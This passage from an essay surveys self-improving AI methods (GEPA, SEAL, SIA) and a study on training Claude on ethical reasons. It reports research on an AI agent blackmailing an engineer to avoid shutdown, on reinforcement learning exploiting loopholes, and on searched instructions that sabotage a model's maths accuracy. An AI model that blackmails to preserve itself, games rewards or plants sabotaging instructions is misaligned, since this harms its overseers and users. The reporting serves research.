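GEPA did better than GRPO on every benchmark except AIME, a maths competition, though it used an average of about 3,900 attempts per benchmark and GRPO used 24,000. Perhaps much of what makes someone good at competition maths can't be put in a sentence, unlike advice about which document to look for.

But GEPA and GRPO differ in more than whether they change text or weights. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback named the documents the system still had to find, while GRPO learned from a numerical score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends separately assessing what a method can express, how efficiently it searches, and how much its feedback reveals. It also describes mixed results since GEPA. One study found that a simpler prompt search method was competitive, although GRPO was better on some tasks, and another found that reinforcement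 learning was better at discovering loopholes.

Written advice developed for one model can help another. Instructions that GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, a different company's model, by 9 points, compared with 12.2 points for instructions developed for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

A system that can read an instruction may still be unable to predict its effect, though. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for harmless-looking instructions that made a model worse at maths. The resulting instructions specified the same answers in the same format but added that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because it ended its responses with a placeholder instead of the answer. An agent that edits its own instructions has to test them, because their effect depends on weights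 it can't read.

### Changing weights without reading them

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present SEAL, a system that lets a model change its own weights indirectly by writing its own training data. They note that giving the model its weights as input is infeasible.

In one experiment, the model reads a passage and writes down several things that follow from it. Ordinary training on the passage and these notes changes the weights, and the model then answers questions without seeing the passage. The model writes several sets of notes for each passage, and further training makes it more likely to write notes like the set that led to the best answers. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B were:

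| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's notes, after it learned to write better ones | 47.0% |

The model got better at training itself without instructions on what makes notes effective or a description of how they changed its weights. It needed only the notes and the scores that followed.

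In another experiment, Zweiger and colleagues had a small model choose settings for its own training on visual puzzles, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples. The share of its choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

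SEAL gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones. Testing a single set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds, and every passage needs questions with known answers. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a system could in principle write any code to modify itself. Both studies, however, let the model choose only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applied.

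Text and weights can also work together. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, alternate between improving a model's instructions with GEPA and training its weights by reinforcement learning. They write that better instructions alone typically can't match the gains from training weights. In their experiments, the combination learned faster than reinforcement learning alone and seemed to level off higher, at 47.4 per cent against 43.0 for predicting what a piece of code will output. (These figures come from curves fitted to the results, so they partly extrapolate.)

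Tiwari and colleagues think that the instructions absorb lessons specific to one task, so the weights don't have to change as much. Their results from training models on maths and then on checking facts fit this explanation. When a model was trained on maths with reinforcement learning alone, its accuracy at checking facts fell to almost zero and stayed there. After the combined training, a model learned to check facts nearly as well as one that had never trained on maths.

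In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that training weights builds "domain intuition that no prompt or scaffold can instil". In their system, one model improves another by rewriting its harness or training its weights. On a test of matching Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges, changes to the harness raised accuracy from 13.5 to 50 per cent, and training the weights then raised it to 70.1.

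That gain is weak evidence of legal intuition. The model wrote programs to classify the cases, so training rewarded it for writing better classifiers. Hebbar and colleagues also say they ran each program on the test cases during training. If these were the same cases used for the final score, the 70.1 per cent is probably too high. The study does show that a single loop can choose between editing text and training weights. Most work still does only one, and *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a framework published in November, deliberately keeps the weights fixed.

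### Training on reasons

A model learned facts from SEAL's notes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied the effects of training a model on written principles about ethical conduct.

They tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and could prevent this through blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests. They then tried several kinds of further training, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

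| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas and discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples looked least like the test, since the AI in them only advises someone and makes no decision of its own. Yet they worked as well as a set of test-like material 28 times the size, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

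Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The reasons may not explain all of the improvement. To produce the better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics, which could have improved the responses in other ways. For the advice examples, a model also rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. The researchers don't fully understand why their methods work. The trained models also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves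 believe, so they hadn't completely adopted the character in the documents.

Even so, the study shows that written principles can change a program's behaviour in situations they don't mention, without being stored as rules to look up. Training on documents before reinforcement learning roughly follows the order in which the Dreyfuses thought people learn, with theory first and experience later.

### What still has to be explicit

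None of these systems needs a complete description of the skill it improves, but people still have to supply something:

| System | What it changes | How it judges a change | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any of its code | By proof | Axioms and a measure of success |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a fixed model | By results on coding tasks | Tasks with tests |
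| GEPA | Written instructions | By scores on training questions | Questions, a scoring method and feedback |
| SEAL | Weights, through data it writes | By answers after training | Passages, questions and answers |

Training weights requires a task to attempt, data to learn from and a score. These only need to be explicit enough for the training program to use them. The score, for example, can come from a reward model without any stated reasons.

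A score of that kind is harder to check than an explicit rule. Anyone can read the rule that a checkmated player loses and see whether a program applies it correctly. But if a reward model scores one story above another for reasons nobody can name, people can only compare its rankings with their own, and may miss the cases where it goes wrong.

For learned systems, the main obstacle to improvement is now largely judging the results of a skill rather than describing the skill. Judgement was always necessary, as Samuel found when he had to stop his program from changing the weight it gave to having more pieces than its opponent. But it wasn't the main obstacle when programmers also had to supply the features or rules. Systems are now easiest to improve at tasks like coding, where tests check results quickly and fairly reliably. A tutoring system would be harder to improve, because the value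 of a good reply may become clear only months later, when the pupil meets a similar problem.

Models can do some of the judging, but Zweiger and colleagues argue that systems which reward themselves can't improve beyond their current ability to evaluate. As a partial solution, they suggest having the model write test questions while it can see a passage, then answer them later without it. The evaluation can then use information that the model lacks when it answers.

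Running code can provide such information too. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small model wrote its own programming tasks, and a code interpreter supplied the correct answers. The researchers ran the process three times and tested each run on 889 questions that the original model had failed to answer correctly. After one generation of training, the three models answered 38, 31 and 34 of them correctly, and after three generations 67, 83 and 59. In earlier versions of the experiment, most of the apparent improvement came from the models adapting to how the test asked its questions, which the researchers found by retesting them with a neutrally worded request.
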